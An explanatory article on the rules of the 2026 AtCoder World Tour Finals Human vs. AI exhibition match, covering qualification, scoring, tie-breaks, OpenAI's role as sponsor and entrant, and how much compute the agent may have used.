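# Rules of the Human vs. AI exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026

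## The contest, its finalists and OpenAI's role

The Human vs. AI exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 was a programming contest between people and an AI agent, held in Tokyo in July 2026. Twenty-four human finalists played, 12 in each of two divisions. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sponsored the event and entered the agent. The agent consisted of a language model and its harness, the software that runs the model repeatedly, executes its code and decides what to submit. It finished first in both divisions. The significance of that result depends on the rules of the match, including who played and how they qualified.

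heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes AtCoder as a Japanese online platform for programming competitions with a worldwide ranking. Everyone in a contest works on the same problems under the same time limit. Contestants send their programs to AtCoder's server, the judge, which runs each program on test inputs and scores it. The World Tour Finals are AtCoder's world championship for the players who did best in its regular contests the year before.

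*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the two-day Heuristic Division ended on the night of Wednesday 8 July 2026, and the Algorithm Division followed on Thursday. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) are consistent with this schedule, as they bar submissions overnight between "Day 1" and "Day 2".

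### Two kinds of problem

The Algorithm Division has five problems, each with an exactly correct answer, so an answer that is off by one scores no points. As a simplified example, suppose a program must count how many pairs in a list of 200,000 whole numbers add up to one million. Checking every pair would take too long, because there are about 20 billion pairs and the judge stops a program after a few seconds. A better program goes through the list once, in 200,000 steps, and keeps a tally of the numbers it has passed. When it reaches 300,000, it looks up how many times 700,000 has already appeared and adds that to the total.

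Any programming student can find that shortcut, but in the finals some of the world's best competitors may take hours to find one, or may not find it at all. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish competitor known as Psyho, calls AtCoder's on-site algorithm problems extremely thinking-heavy and relatively easy to implement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Once a competitor has the idea, the code can be short.

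The Heuristic Division has a single problem, whose best solution nobody can find in practice. AtCoder (2025) described the goal of one of its heuristic contests as creating a better solution where the optimal one is difficult to find. For example, suppose a van has to visit 1,000 addresses and return to its depot by as short a route as possible. No computer can check every possible order, so a program can start with any route and repeatedly reverse a random stretch of it, keeping each change that shortens the route, until time runs out. Any route that visits every address is valid, and shorter routes score higher.

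With this method, the program soon reaches a route that no single reversal improves, although much better routes exist. A common remedy is simulated annealing, in which the program accepts some changes that worsen the route early in its run and progressively fewer later. Much of the skill lies in choosing which changes to try and in making each trial fast. One 2026 finalist, bowwowforeach, lists "simulated annealing speed-up battles" as a favorite kind of problem in the player profiles on AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* (2026).

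Heuristic contests have two time limits, which newcomers tend to confuse. In the previous year's final, contestants had ten hours to write a program, and the program had two seconds to run, according to the schedule and task list on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025).

### The 2025 match

That final, on 16 July 2025, was also the scene of an earlier match between OpenAI and the human finalists. OpenAI's model ran for the full ten hours without human help, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the day and lost the lead to Psyho towards the end. Psyho finished on 1,812,272,558,909 points and the model on 1,654,675,725,406, a margin of about 9.5 percent, by the figures in GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model came second, ahead of everyone else in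 the room. (How many that was is oddly unclear: Understanding AI counts eleven human rivals for Psyho, heise online only ten.)

Psyho was 41 when he won. He had worked at OpenAI, which made the model he beat, and had retired five years earlier, according to *Competition shows humans are still better than AI at coding* (2025). He studied computer science in Warsaw, and the University of Warsaw (2025) lists first places at the Imagine Cup in 2007 and the TopCoder Open in 2008, and a place in the final of Google Code Jam in 2006. After beating the model, he wrote that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)". The name of AtCoder's 2026 prize, the Humanity Prevails Award, seems to echo that line. He also thought he would probably be the last human to win the title.

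OpenAI did not enter the 2025 Algorithm Division, which AtCoder ran the next day. The outlet Understanding AI wrote that the company's models weren't good enough, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. If that was true in July, it was becoming less true by the autumn. In late September an AI solved the third of four problems in AtCoder Grand Contest 073, one of the qualifying contests for the Algorithm final. AtCoder (2025) apologized to the players. Its rules at the time allowed AI in these contests, on the assumption that the organizers would not set problems an AI could solve more or less alone. An agent built by the company Sakana AI later won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 human participants, at a computing cost that Sakana AI reported as about $1,300.

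### How the finalists qualified

AtCoder chose the 2026 finalists with a points system called GP30. A player who finishes in the top 30 of a designated contest gets points: 100 for first place, 75 for second, 60 for third, 50 for fourth, and so on down to 1 for thirtieth. Only contests that started in 2025 counted. The Algorithm Division used the AtCoder Grand Contests, all at full weight. The Heuristic Division used the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, with long contests at full weight and short ones at half. AtCoder invited the 12 players with the highest totals in each division.

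Players who tie share the average of the points for the places they cover, so three people tied for first each get (100 + 75 + 60) / 3 points, or about 78. If players tie for twelfth place in the final table, the one with the higher AtCoder rating at the end of 2025 advances. AtCoder also scales up the total of any player who cannot compete in a contest because they helped to set it. If the season's contests have a total weight of X, the player helped to set contests of weight Y, and the player scored S points in the rest, the adjusted total is S / (X − Y) × X. For example, a player who misses contests of weight 2 in a season of weight 10 and scores 240 points in the others gets 300.

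A GP30 total measures a player's best finishes in one year, which is slightly different from strength. Kevin090228 qualified fourth for the Algorithm Division with a rating of 3019, the lowest of the 12 who played, while jiangly, rated 3607, qualified seventh. The September contest with the AI-solved problem also adds some noise, because AtCoder had announced that it would count for GP30 and the rules let players use AI. It is hard to say how much this changed anyone's total.

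Finalists had to play on site. AtCoder paid for flights and hotels and invited the next player in the ranking if a finalist could not attend. The names below come from the heuristic profiles and from AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* (2026).

| Algorithm finalist | GP30 rank | Points | Heuristic finalist | GP30 rank | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tourist (Belarus) | 1 | 277 | eijirou (Japan) | 2 | 374.5 |
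| ksun48 (Canada) | 2 | 266 | Shun_PI (Japan) | 3 | 373.6 |
| liuhengxi (China) | 3 | 205 | saharan (Japan) | 4 | 365 |
| Kevin090228 (China) | 4 | 185 | nikaj (Georgia) | 5 | 343.5 |
| ecnerwala (United States) | 6 | 173 | montplusa (Japan) | 6 | 338 |
| jiangly (China) | 7 | 129 | yosupo (Japan) | 7 | 286.5 |
| tour1st (China) | 8 (tie) | 114 | rhoo (Japan) | 8 | 284.5 |
| turmax (country "other") | 8 (tie) | 114 | terry_u16 (Japan) | 9 | 264.5 |
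| noimi (Japan) | 8 (tie) | 114 | asi1024 (Japan) | 10 | 240 |
| gblaasnicse (China) | 11 | 107 | MathGorilla (Japan) | 11 | 237 |
| Nachia (Japan) | 13 | 98 | bowwowforeach (Japan) | 12 | 213.5 |
| peti1234 (Hungary) | 14 | 89 | yokozuna57 (Japan) | 13 | 206.5 |

(The players tourist and tour1st are different people.)

Both lists have gaps. In the Algorithm Division, ranks 5 and 12 are missing, and ranks 13 and 14 moved up. In the Heuristic Division, rank 1 is missing, and yokozuna57, who ranked 13th, got the free place. Similarly, maroonrk announced in *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2024 Announcement (with Unrated Mirror)* (2024) that the eighth-placed player, cnnfls_csy, could not come and that ugly2333 had advanced instead. The 2026 profiles have no such note, so they don't show who held heuristic rank 1 or why that person did not play. Psyho is the obvious guess, since he was the reigning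 champion and attended as a commentator instead of competing, but neither the profiles nor the press reports connect him with the vacant place.

Whoever finished first had more than 374.5 points, but their lead over eijirou could have been small or large. The players in second and third place were less than a point apart.

Both fields were very strong, but each lacked top players. Strictly, then, the match did not pit the agent against all the best human programmers in the world, as some descriptions of it suggest. The heuristic field was 12 of the top 13 players of one season, without the top-ranked player or the 2025 champion. The algorithm field was 12 of the top 14, without zhoukangyang, who had finished first and second in the last two finals and then failed to qualify. Tourist, ksun48, ecnerwala and jiangly all have ratings above 3600. The heuristic finalists included terry_u16, the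 runner-up among the humans in 2025, and montplusa, who was fifth.

The missing player probably would not have changed the heuristic result. Psyho told Understanding AI that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the agent's score, though he stressed how hard that is to estimate. One extra finalist could not be expected to close a gap that large. Still, the absence is a good reason not to call the finalists "the best humans."

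The finalists seem to have known that they could lose to the AI. When AtCoder asked each of them about their hopes for the event, ksun48 answered "Lose gracefully to LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), and Nikaj answered "Not letting AI win". Yosupo skipped most of the questionnaire but, when asked which competitive programmers deserved respect, said that ChatGPT Pro was now one of them.

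### OpenAI as sponsor and entrant

OpenAI sponsored the finals and competed in them in both 2025 and 2026, and both roles were public. Before the 2025 finals, AtCoder (2025) announced in a single sentence that OpenAI would be a sponsor and that top human programmers would play against an AI developed by OpenAI. In a message on AtCoder's page for that year's heuristic final, OpenAI said it was "delighted to sponsor" the event and wished all participants luck.

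The 2026 contest pages for both divisions, the heuristic one and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), have a "Sponsor" heading and announce an exhibition match with "an AI agent from OpenAI". The Decoder calls the whole event OpenAI-sponsored. The contest pages don't give the amount or terms of the sponsorship, so it is unclear from them what share of the costs OpenAI paid or whether the agreement included terms about the match, such as the choice of problems or the conditions for the agent.

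It matters who wrote the problems because a sponsor that also competes has an interest in which problems are chosen and in seeing them early, and an organizer has an interest in keeping its sponsor happy. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), the page of a parallel contest that let the public try the same five problems, credits maroonrk as the writer for the Algorithm Division. Maroonrk regularly writes AtCoder problems, including those for the 2025 Algorithm final and the Grand Contest with the AI-solved problem. For the 2025 Algorithm final, AtCoder (2025) also named the testers who tried the problems beforehand, including maspy and IH19980412. It is less clear who wrote the 2026 heuristic problem. The writer of the 2025 heuristic problem was wata_admin, who also set at least one of the 2025 qualifiers.

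AtCoder's contest pages do not describe how the organizers kept the 2026 problems from OpenAI before the start. This omission should not be given much weight, since the pages do not describe how the problems were kept from the human finalists either, and contest organizers routinely guard their problems but rarely write about it. But OpenAI was a sponsor of the event, which human finalists usually are not, and AtCoder could easily have added a sentence or two on the subject.

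The little indirect evidence available points away from a leak. In the Algorithm final, the agent made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems and needed about three hours to solve the first of them. According to The Decoder, Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the livestream that these two were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before. Minaiev has an interest in denying a leak. The agent's slow progress is better evidence, because Psyho was posting about it as it happened, and a team that already had the solutions would have had to fake hours of failure for no clear benefit.

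According to Understanding AI, the organizers designed the heuristic problem to help humans succeed. If so, AtCoder chose the problem with the match in mind and favored the human contestants over its sponsor.

Press coverage mentions OpenAI's double role as sponsor and entrant without dwelling on it. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had sponsored the competition in which its model came second, and it mentioned the sponsorship again in 2026. Neither article alleges misconduct or includes a comment from AtCoder or OpenAI on the arrangement. A reader who commented under AtCoder's 2025 announcement asked whether OpenAI would enter a publicly available model, such as o3-pro, or a stronger internal one. After the 2025 match, OpenAI still had not revealed exactly which model had played.

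## How the Algorithm Division was timed and scored

The finalists and the agent had seven hours for the five problems of the Algorithm Division. AtCoder's page for the parallel open contest lists the length as 420 minutes, and Understanding AI also reports seven hours for the final. The previous year's final was two hours shorter, at 300 minutes, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025).

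### What each problem was worth

Problems A and B were worth 900 points each, C was worth 1,500, and D and E were worth 2,500 each, for a total of 8,300. These values are in effect the organizers' advance estimate of each problem's difficulty. In AtCoder Grand Contest 065, an earlier contest in the qualifying series, players had 180 minutes for six problems worth between 500 and 1,600 points. A and B had the same value as the third and fourth problems of that contest, and C was worth about as much as each of its two hardest. D and E were worth far more than any problem in that contest, and more than the hardest problem of the 2025 final, which was worth 2,000.

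Even some of the best programmers in the world may score zero at this level. In the profiles in AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026), peti1234, who had finished fifth in an earlier final, hoped "to reach a positive score", and Kevin090228 hoped to solve at least one problem.

D and E together made up 60 percent of all the points, so a player's choice of problems mattered a great deal. Someone who spent all seven hours on D and solved only that would finish with 2,500 points, ahead of someone who solved A and C for 2,400. But it would be a gamble, because without a correct program for D, the player would score nothing. Ecnerwala, who won the 2024 final, credits that win to that contest's problem E.

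### Feedback during the contest

AtCoder ran the final with full feedback, meaning the judge tested each program during the contest and contestants learned whether it had passed while they still had time to fix it or try another idea. On the Grand Contest 065 page, AtCoder adds that in this format only the results of programs submitted during the contest determine the ranking. No later round of tests can change it.

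A program can fail by giving a wrong answer or by running too long. According to AtCoder's *ルール* (the site's general rules), the judge measures both elapsed time and total processor time, and counts whichever is larger. Splitting work among four processors therefore doesn't help a program meet the time limit, because it may finish sooner but its total processor time does not fall. The agent could use a lot of computing power to look for a solution, but the program it submitted was timed the same way as everyone else's.

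### How ties are broken

AtCoder ranks contestants by total score. If two have the same score, the one with the lower penalty ranks higher. The formula is:

penalty = time taken to reach the current score + 5 minutes × number of incorrect attempts

The first term is the time of the last submission that earned points. Earlier solve times don't count, so whether a player solves A after ten minutes or two hours doesn't affect the penalty if they solve another problem later. Solving one more problem always helps, even though it raises the penalty, because it also raises the score, and players are ranked by score first.

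The contest page does not specify which incorrect attempts count, but under AtCoder's general rules, a failed attempt counts only if the player later solves the same problem. In one of AtCoder's examples, a contestant solves A and B, fails three times on C without ever solving it, and solves D after 88 minutes and 22 seconds. The contestant's final time is 88:22 because the failures on C add nothing. A program that the judge cannot compile (turn into runnable code) also doesn't count as a failed attempt.

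This example of a tie-break uses invented times. Aoi and Ben both solve A, B and D, so each has 4,300 points. Aoi solves D last, after 380 minutes and three wrong submissions for it, so her penalty is 380 + 3 × 5 = 395 minutes. Ben solves his last problem after 390 minutes. He makes no wrong submissions on the three problems he solves, but makes six on C, which he never solves. Wrong submissions on unsolved problems don't count, so his penalty is 390 minutes and he ranks above Aoi. If AtCoder counted every wrong submission, his penalty would be 420 minutes and he would rank below her.

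The penalty for a failed attempt is small. It is five minutes, a little over one percent of a seven-hour contest, and it applies only if the player goes on to solve the problem. This probably suits an AI agent better than a person, since an agent can write complete programs much faster and so has more of them to try. AtCoder had already used the same five-minute penalty in Grand Contest 065, where it was a larger share of a three-hour contest.

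### The course of play

The agent solved A, B and C quickly. According to The Decoder, which followed Psyho's posts during the contest, the agent still hadn't solved D or E after two hours, despite multiple attempts. None of the humans had solved more than one problem by then. The agent solved D after about three hours and E some time later.

The AI scored all 8,300 points. The best of the 12 humans, tour1st, scored 4,300.

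With these point values, tour1st could only have reached 4,300 by solving both 900-point problems and one of the 2,500-point problems. The Decoder reports that no human solved C or E, so the third problem must have been D.

| Problem | Points | Agent | tour1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved | solved |
| B | 900 | solved | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved | not solved |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about 3 hours | solved |
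| E | 2,500 | solved last | not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

Understanding AI reports that two problems went unsolved by all 12 humans but does not say which. The Decoder names C and E, which fits both that count and tour1st's score. The score rules out D and E, the two most valuable problems.

It is slightly odd that no human solved C, which was worth 1,000 points less than D and gave the agent little trouble. A human did solve D, which the agent was stuck on for hours. C may have been harder for people than the organizers expected. Or the strongest players may have skipped it because D and E were worth more, and most of them then ran out of time. The scores fit either explanation.

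### How hard D and E were

Psyho, who knows AtCoder's on-site finals well, thought problems D and E were unusually hard even by AtCoder's standards. Borys Minaiev, the OpenAI researcher who spoke on the livestream, agreed. Minaiev is a good judge of their difficulty because he is a former world champion of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university teams. However, he also had an interest in the agent's reputation.

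Minaiev said that what was happening was pretty unexpected, as he had thought the agent would solve everything. In his team's tests on earlier competitions, it had typically needed less than an hour for a complete set of problems, and it handled A, B and C at about that pace. Earlier competitions may be an easier test than the final, whose problems were new, because people publish and discuss solutions afterwards and some of that material could end up in a model's training data. This could explain some of the difference between under an hour and more than three hours, although the high point values of D and E suggest that most of it came from the difficulty of the problems.

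Psyho took the agent's struggle with D as evidence that AI has moved past the stage where it either finds a correct solution quickly or is completely helpless. The contest supports his view, since the agent failed repeatedly on D and E before solving both. It is less clear whether the agent built on its failed attempts, as a person would, or kept making fresh attempts until one worked. Its harness was meant to scale up computing during the contest, which is compatible with both explanations.

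### What the agent needed to win

The agent won by a wide margin, but it needed to solve at least one of the two hardest problems, D and E, to win. With only A, B and C, it would have scored 900 + 900 + 1,500 = 3,300 points and lost to tour1st by 1,000. Solving either D or E as well would have brought it to 5,800 points, enough to win by 1,500.

| Problems solved by the agent | Agent's score | tour1st's score | Winner |
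|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3,300 | 4,300 | tour1st |
| A, B, C and either D or E | 5,800 | 4,300 | agent |
| all five (what happened) | 8,300 | 4,300 | agent |

In the first case, tour1st would also have met the condition for the Humanity Prevails Award. Any finalist who solved D and one of the two easy problems would have had 3,400 points, enough to beat an agent stuck on A, B and C.

That outcome depends on how AtCoder weights its problems. If every problem counted the same, an agent that solved A, B and C would have tied with tour1st at three problems each, and the penalty would have decided the match. The agent would almost certainly have won, because it solved its three early. No human had solved more than one problem after two hours, so tour1st must have taken longer than that to solve three. The agent's failures on D and E would not have added to its penalty, since it never solved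 those problems in this scenario. The humans' best chance therefore came from the 2,500 points AtCoder assigned to D.

Judging by the timing, the agent did not come close to losing. It solved D with about four hours left, and from then on it had at least 5,800 points, more than any human's final score. It would very likely have won a 300-minute final like the one in 2025. It was also ahead after two hours, with 3,300 points, when no human had more than 2,500.

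An older version of the agent might well have lost. Minaiev said that six months earlier his team could not have solved most of these problems. Taken literally, that means it would have solved at most two of the five. If those two were among A, B and C, the agent would have scored no more than 2,400 points.

The failed attempts on D and E added to the agent's penalty but did not affect its rank, because penalties only separate contestants with equal scores and nobody else had 8,300 points. The agent would still have finished first if it had submitted 100 wrong programs before solving the two problems, which would have added 500 minutes to its penalty, more than the length of the contest.

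The penalty could have mattered only if a human had tied the agent on points. Suppose a finalist had also solved all five problems, finishing after 400 minutes with no mistakes, while the agent finished after 350 minutes with 12 failed attempts that counted. The agent's penalty would have been 350 + 60 = 410 minutes, and the human would have won. But tying the agent required solving C, and no human did.

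## How the Heuristic Division was timed and scored

The 12 finalists and the agent had two days for the Heuristic Division's single problem, with no extra points for finding a good solution early. Entrants could use any programming language available on AtCoder. The choice matters because a program in a fast language such as C++ can usually try many times more changes in a few seconds than the same program in Python.

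AtCoder calls the final an individual competition and prohibits contestants from publishing their solutions before it ends. Resubmitting carries no penalty, but contestants must wait at least five minutes between submissions.

### How many submissions an entrant could make

The five-minute wait between submissions is the same as in 2025. It allows 12 submissions an hour, or 120 in the ten-hour 2025 final. The total for 2026 depends on the contest hours, and AtCoder's list of rules gives the overnight closure, from 22:00 on Day 1 to 08:00 on Day 2, but not the start and finish times.

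The 2025 final ran from 09:00 to 19:00. If AtCoder kept those times, starting at 09:00 on Day 1 and finishing at 19:00 on Day 2, submissions were open for 13 hours on the first day and 11 on the second. At 12 submissions an hour, an entrant could then make 288 over those 24 hours. The limit could not exceed 456 whatever the start and finish times, because Day 1 has only 22 hours before the closure and Day 2 has only 16 after it.

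A person would struggle to make a worthwhile change every five minutes for two days, though an agent might manage it. The wait limits only how often entrants can find out how a program does on AtCoder's inputs, because they can also test programs on their own inputs without submitting them.

### The provisional ranking and the system test

During the contest, AtCoder displays a provisional ranking. Afterwards, it determines the final ranking by running a system test on more inputs, none of which it used for the provisional ranking. In the Algorithm Division, the results contestants saw during the contest were final.

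The system test needs new inputs because some programs do well on the first set by luck. Suppose an entrant submits 288 equally good programs whose provisional scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 percent. On average, the top-scoring one will look almost 3 percent better than it is. Choosing that program gives the entrant no advantage in the system test, because the new inputs played no part in the choice.

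AtCoder tests only the last program from each entrant that compiled, even if an earlier one was better, so a late change can significantly lower the entrant's score. In an invented example, Mei is working on the delivery-van problem, where a shorter route earns a higher score. The addresses in the three provisional inputs happen to be in tight clusters. Shortly before the end, she adds a step that makes the van finish one cluster before starting the next.

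| Inputs | Mei's earlier program | Mei's last program |
|---|---|---|
| Three provisional inputs | 100 + 101 + 99 = 300 | 108 + 107 + 106 = 321 |
| Five new inputs | 100 + 98 + 102 + 99 + 101 = 500 | 107 + 84 + 86 + 108 + 85 = 470 |

Her provisional score rises by 7 percent. But only two of the five new inputs are clustered, and on the other three the extra step makes the route longer. She finishes with 470 points and loses to a rival with 485, whom she would have beaten with her earlier program. A real contest normally uses far more inputs, so a change this large is unlikely, but a smaller one can reverse the order of two competitors with close scores.

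Under the rule, only a compile error keeps a new submission from replacing the previous one. Read literally, the rule means that a program that compiles but crashes or runs out of time on every input still replaces a good one.

An entrant who notices such a mistake can resubmit the earlier program, but only after the five-minute wait. A program submitted in the last five minutes is therefore final. In its regular Heuristic Contest 066, AtCoder warns contestants to make sure their last submission is the right one.

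The rule was the same for everyone, but the agent probably faced less of this risk than a tired person at the end of the second day, provided its harness first tested each program on many generated inputs.

### The overnight break

The overnight closure lasted ten hours, as long as the entire 2025 final. AtCoder's rule closes submissions during those hours but, read literally, allows finalists to keep coding and OpenAI to leave the agent running. AtCoder may have given the entrants stricter instructions in Tokyo. Neither its published contest rules nor The Decoder's account of the match shows whether the finalists or the agent kept working overnight.

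This matters because an agent doesn't need sleep. Nine of the 12 finalists told AtCoder how long they usually sleep, and their answers range from six to ten hours. A normal night's sleep would take up the whole closure for yokozuna57, who sleeps ten hours. Montplusa sleeps six or seven and would have three or four hours left.

The table shows how much this matters, assuming again that the contest ran from 09:00 on Day 1 to 19:00 on Day 2, and also that a finalist allowed to work overnight slept for eight hours and worked for the other two.

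| Who could work during the closure | Agent's working hours | Finalist's working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 24 |
| Everyone | 34 | 26 |
| Only the agent | 34 | 24 |
| Only the finalists | 24 | 26 |

Running overnight would have given the agent about 42 percent more time than stopping at 22:00. The extra hours might have helped less than that suggests, since improvements usually get harder to find as a program gets better. They could also have helped a lot if the agent had used them to try a completely different approach. If the organizers allowed it, finalists might also have left a computer searching for better settings for their programs while they slept.

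The break also gave the humans an advantage, because a night's rest helps people but not programs. GovTech reported that Psyho was "completely exhausted" and "barely alive" after the 2025 final. With submissions closed, no finalist had to decide whether to go to bed while watching rivals climb the provisional ranking.

The agent's submission history would be good evidence of whether it kept working overnight. If its first program on Day 2 scored far above its last on Day 1, it probably had. Without a large increase, it might have stopped, or it might have run all night without finding anything better.

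### A problem designed to help humans

Understanding AI reported that the organizers meant the problem to help humans. Neither AtCoder's contest rules nor The Decoder's article includes the problem, its scoring formula or the final scores, so it is unclear from them which features were supposed to help. The finalists' profiles give some idea of what such features might be.

Several finalists prefer problems that reward insight. Eijirou likes those that need "deep and natural observations", and Shun_PI likes to reason from insights until a direction emerges. Bowwowforeach, however, enjoys problems where the score keeps rising with more optimization. Such problems would seem to suit an agent, which can make and test small improvements for hours. An organizer who wanted to help the humans would probably look for a problem whose main difficulty is finding the right idea.

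But insight problems can be very hard for people too. Shun_PI thinks the most challenging problem is one that nobody can start without a brilliant idea for a simple method. Four of the 12 finalists (eijirou, nikaj, terry_u16 and MathGorilla) named Silhouette Block Puzzle Creation, from Heuristic Contest 019, as the hardest problem they had ever solved. If the organizers had relied too heavily on insight problems, most of the finalists could have got stuck as well.

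Nikaj said he likes problems with low variance, "since they make testing faster". Suppose a change to a program improves its score by 1 percent on average, but the effect on any single input has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average effect over n inputs then has a standard error of 10/√n points, so it takes about 400 inputs to reduce the error to half a point, or half the true gain. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, 16 inputs are enough.

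With a two-second time limit, as in 2025, testing one program on a single processor core takes about half a minute for 16 inputs and more than 13 minutes for 400. High variance means more inputs are needed, so it is a bigger problem for someone with one computer than for someone with hundreds of processors. If the agent had much more computing power than the finalists, a low-variance problem would have been one way to make the match more even.

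The two-day format may also have been meant to help the human contestants. Psyho's late comeback in 2025 could suggest that people benefit more than AI from extra time, but one match is weak evidence, and an agent that keeps finding improvements also benefits from a longer contest.

The agent won easily. Psyho wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". Either the problem didn't favor humans as much as the organizers intended, or it did and the agent was strong enough to win anyway, which would be more impressive. Determining which is true would require seeing how the same agent and finalists did on an ordinary heuristic problem.

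### What the scores can show

A percentage lead, such as Psyho's 9.5 percent in 2025, depends heavily on the formula that turns an answer into points.

The same two routes can produce very different percentage leads, depending on the scoring formula. Suppose one entrant finds a van route of 100 kilometers and another finds one of 95. If the score is 10,000 divided by the length, they get 100 and about 105 points, so the second entrant leads by about 5 percent. If the score is 110 minus the length, they get 10 and 15 points, and the lead is 50 percent. If it is 1,000 minus the length, they get 900 and 905 points, and the lead is about half a percent.

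Even with a sensible formula, equal gains in score don't take equal skill. A beginner might shorten a bad route by 20 percent in an hour, while an expert might need a day to shorten an excellent one by another 1 percent. A small lead near the best possible score can therefore represent a lot of work, and a single idea that the other entrants missed can produce a large lead.

If a contest scores each input relative to the best answer anyone found, the agent's presence can also change the order of the humans. In the invented example below, lower costs are better, and each entrant's score on an input is the lowest cost anyone achieved divided by the entrant's own cost.

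| Entrant | Cost on input 1 | Cost on input 2 | Total score without the agent | Total score with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finalist A | 100 | 200 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| Finalist B | 110 | 180 | 1.91 | 1.41 |
| Agent | 100 | 90 | none | 2.00 |

Finalist B beats finalist A when only the humans are counted. When the agent is included, its excellent answer to the second input makes B's lead over A on that input worth fewer points, and A moves ahead. If the 2026 final used relative scoring, the human ranking could have depended on whether AtCoder included the agent when calculating it.

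AtCoder listed the exhibition standings for the 2025 final separately from the ordinary ones. The problem's writer, wata_admin, also posted two sets of detailed standings, one marked "with OpenAI", on AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning (System Test) Editorial* (2025). For 2026, a breakdown by input would be more informative than a ratio of totals, because an agent that beat every finalist on almost every input would have shown a more general superiority than one that built its lead on a few.

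Psyho instead measured the margin in time, guessing that humans would have needed at least a few more days. A measure in days avoids the problem of the scoring formula and is easier to interpret than a percentage. If the contest kept the 2025 start and finish times, three more 14-hour days would have added 42 hours to the original 24, nearly tripling the finalists' working time.

The estimate is still one person's guess. Psyho hadn't spent two days competing on the problem, although as the 2025 champion he knows better than most how quickly a top competitor improves. He also had little reason to overstate the agent's ability, since he had beaten its predecessor.

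If he is roughly right, the uncertainty about the overnight break probably matters less for the finalists' chances, because ten more hours of work would not have closed a gap of several days. But the agent may get far more done in ten hours than a person does, so we still don't know how much of that gap might have come from the agent working overnight.

Psyho's guess is also about the score the agent had when the contest ended. In a longer match, the agent could have kept improving too, and the humans would have had to improve faster than it did to catch up.

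## What the agent ran on and under what limits

On the contest pages for both divisions, AtCoder calls the agent only "an AI agent from OpenAI" and sets no rule about which model OpenAI could enter, how many computers it could use or what its staff could do during the match. The fullest description in press coverage comes from a few remarks Borys Minaiev of OpenAI made on a livestream during the Algorithm Division. According to The Decoder, he described the agent as a model with a small harness to scale compute at test time. He said the model was comparable to GPT-5.6 and the system had no internet access.

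### The model

GPT-5.6 was new that week. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July 2026, the Thursday of the Algorithm final, and describes three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. As reported, Minaiev didn't specify which one he meant. Sol is the natural guess, because a researcher comparing his team's entry with a new model family presumably has the best model in mind.

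"Comparable" is vague too. The agent may have run on Sol itself, or on an internal model that did about as well in OpenAI's tests. If it was Sol or something close to it, outsiders could roughly repeat the test by building their own harness and giving Sol the five problems from the Algorithm final, without web access because people may have posted solutions since July. If Sol solved A, B and C quickly and D after a few hundred attempts, that would fit Minaiev's description and give some idea of how much compute the agent needed. If Sol never solved D, the agent probably had a stronger model, a better harness or much more compute.

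This is still more than OpenAI disclosed in 2025, when it did not name its model. heise online described that year's entry as specially adapted. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has stressed that it didn't train the systems it used in other contests for each competition. It is unclear whether this also applies to the 2026 AtCoder agent.

### What a small harness can do

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a problem, rather than during training. A harness can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, running many attempts in parallel, or feeding the results of failed attempts into new ones. "Small" presumably describes the software rather than the number of computers behind it, since a short script can start ten thousand copies of a model.

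If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63 percent for 100 attempts and more than 99 percent for 500. With enough computers, 500 simultaneous attempts take no longer than the slowest of them. The real gain is usually smaller because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and there is no gain if the model has no chance of finding the key idea.

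The harness also needs a way to pick out the correct program. For algorithm problems, a common method is to write a second program that is slow but obviously correct, and test each candidate against it on small inputs. The agent can then discard any candidate whose answers differ before submitting.

Compute may have decided the Algorithm Division. Suppose the agent kept making fresh attempts at problem D at a steady rate and needed three hours to find a correct program. With a quarter of the computers, the same number of attempts would have taken 12 hours, longer than the seven-hour contest. If the agent had also failed to solve E, it would have finished with 3,300 points, behind tour1st's 4,300. With half the computers, D would have taken six hours and the agent would still have won.

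These numbers are only an illustration. The agent may have been lucky or unlucky on D, and extra copies would have mattered less if it built on its own failures instead of starting afresh. But nobody can rule out the quarter-compute scenario without knowing how much compute the agent used. Neither AtCoder's contest pages nor The Decoder's article gives a figure for the agent's processors, parallel runs, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or cost, and the contest pages set no cap on any of them. OpenAI may have given numbers elsewhere, such as in another part of the livestream.

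### Internet access

"No internet access" probably means that the agent could not search the web or download anything. The agent probably still had a network connection, because models of this class run in data centers and OpenAI would otherwise have had to bring a large amount of hardware to Tokyo.

In the Algorithm Division, the restriction probably didn't hurt the agent's performance much, because the problems were new and a model like GPT-5.6 has already learned the standard methods from its training data. The restriction mainly protected the result. The public could try the same problems in the open contest, so someone could have posted a solution online while the finalists were still working.

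### Whether the same setup played the heuristic match

Minaiev made his remarks on Thursday, after the Heuristic Division ended on Wednesday night. The reported remarks don't mention the heuristic match, so applying them to that match is an inference.

OpenAI probably used the same model on both occasions, since it had little reason to switch overnight unless it had another that was better at optimization. The internet ban probably applied both times too, though AtCoder's heuristic page has no rule about it.

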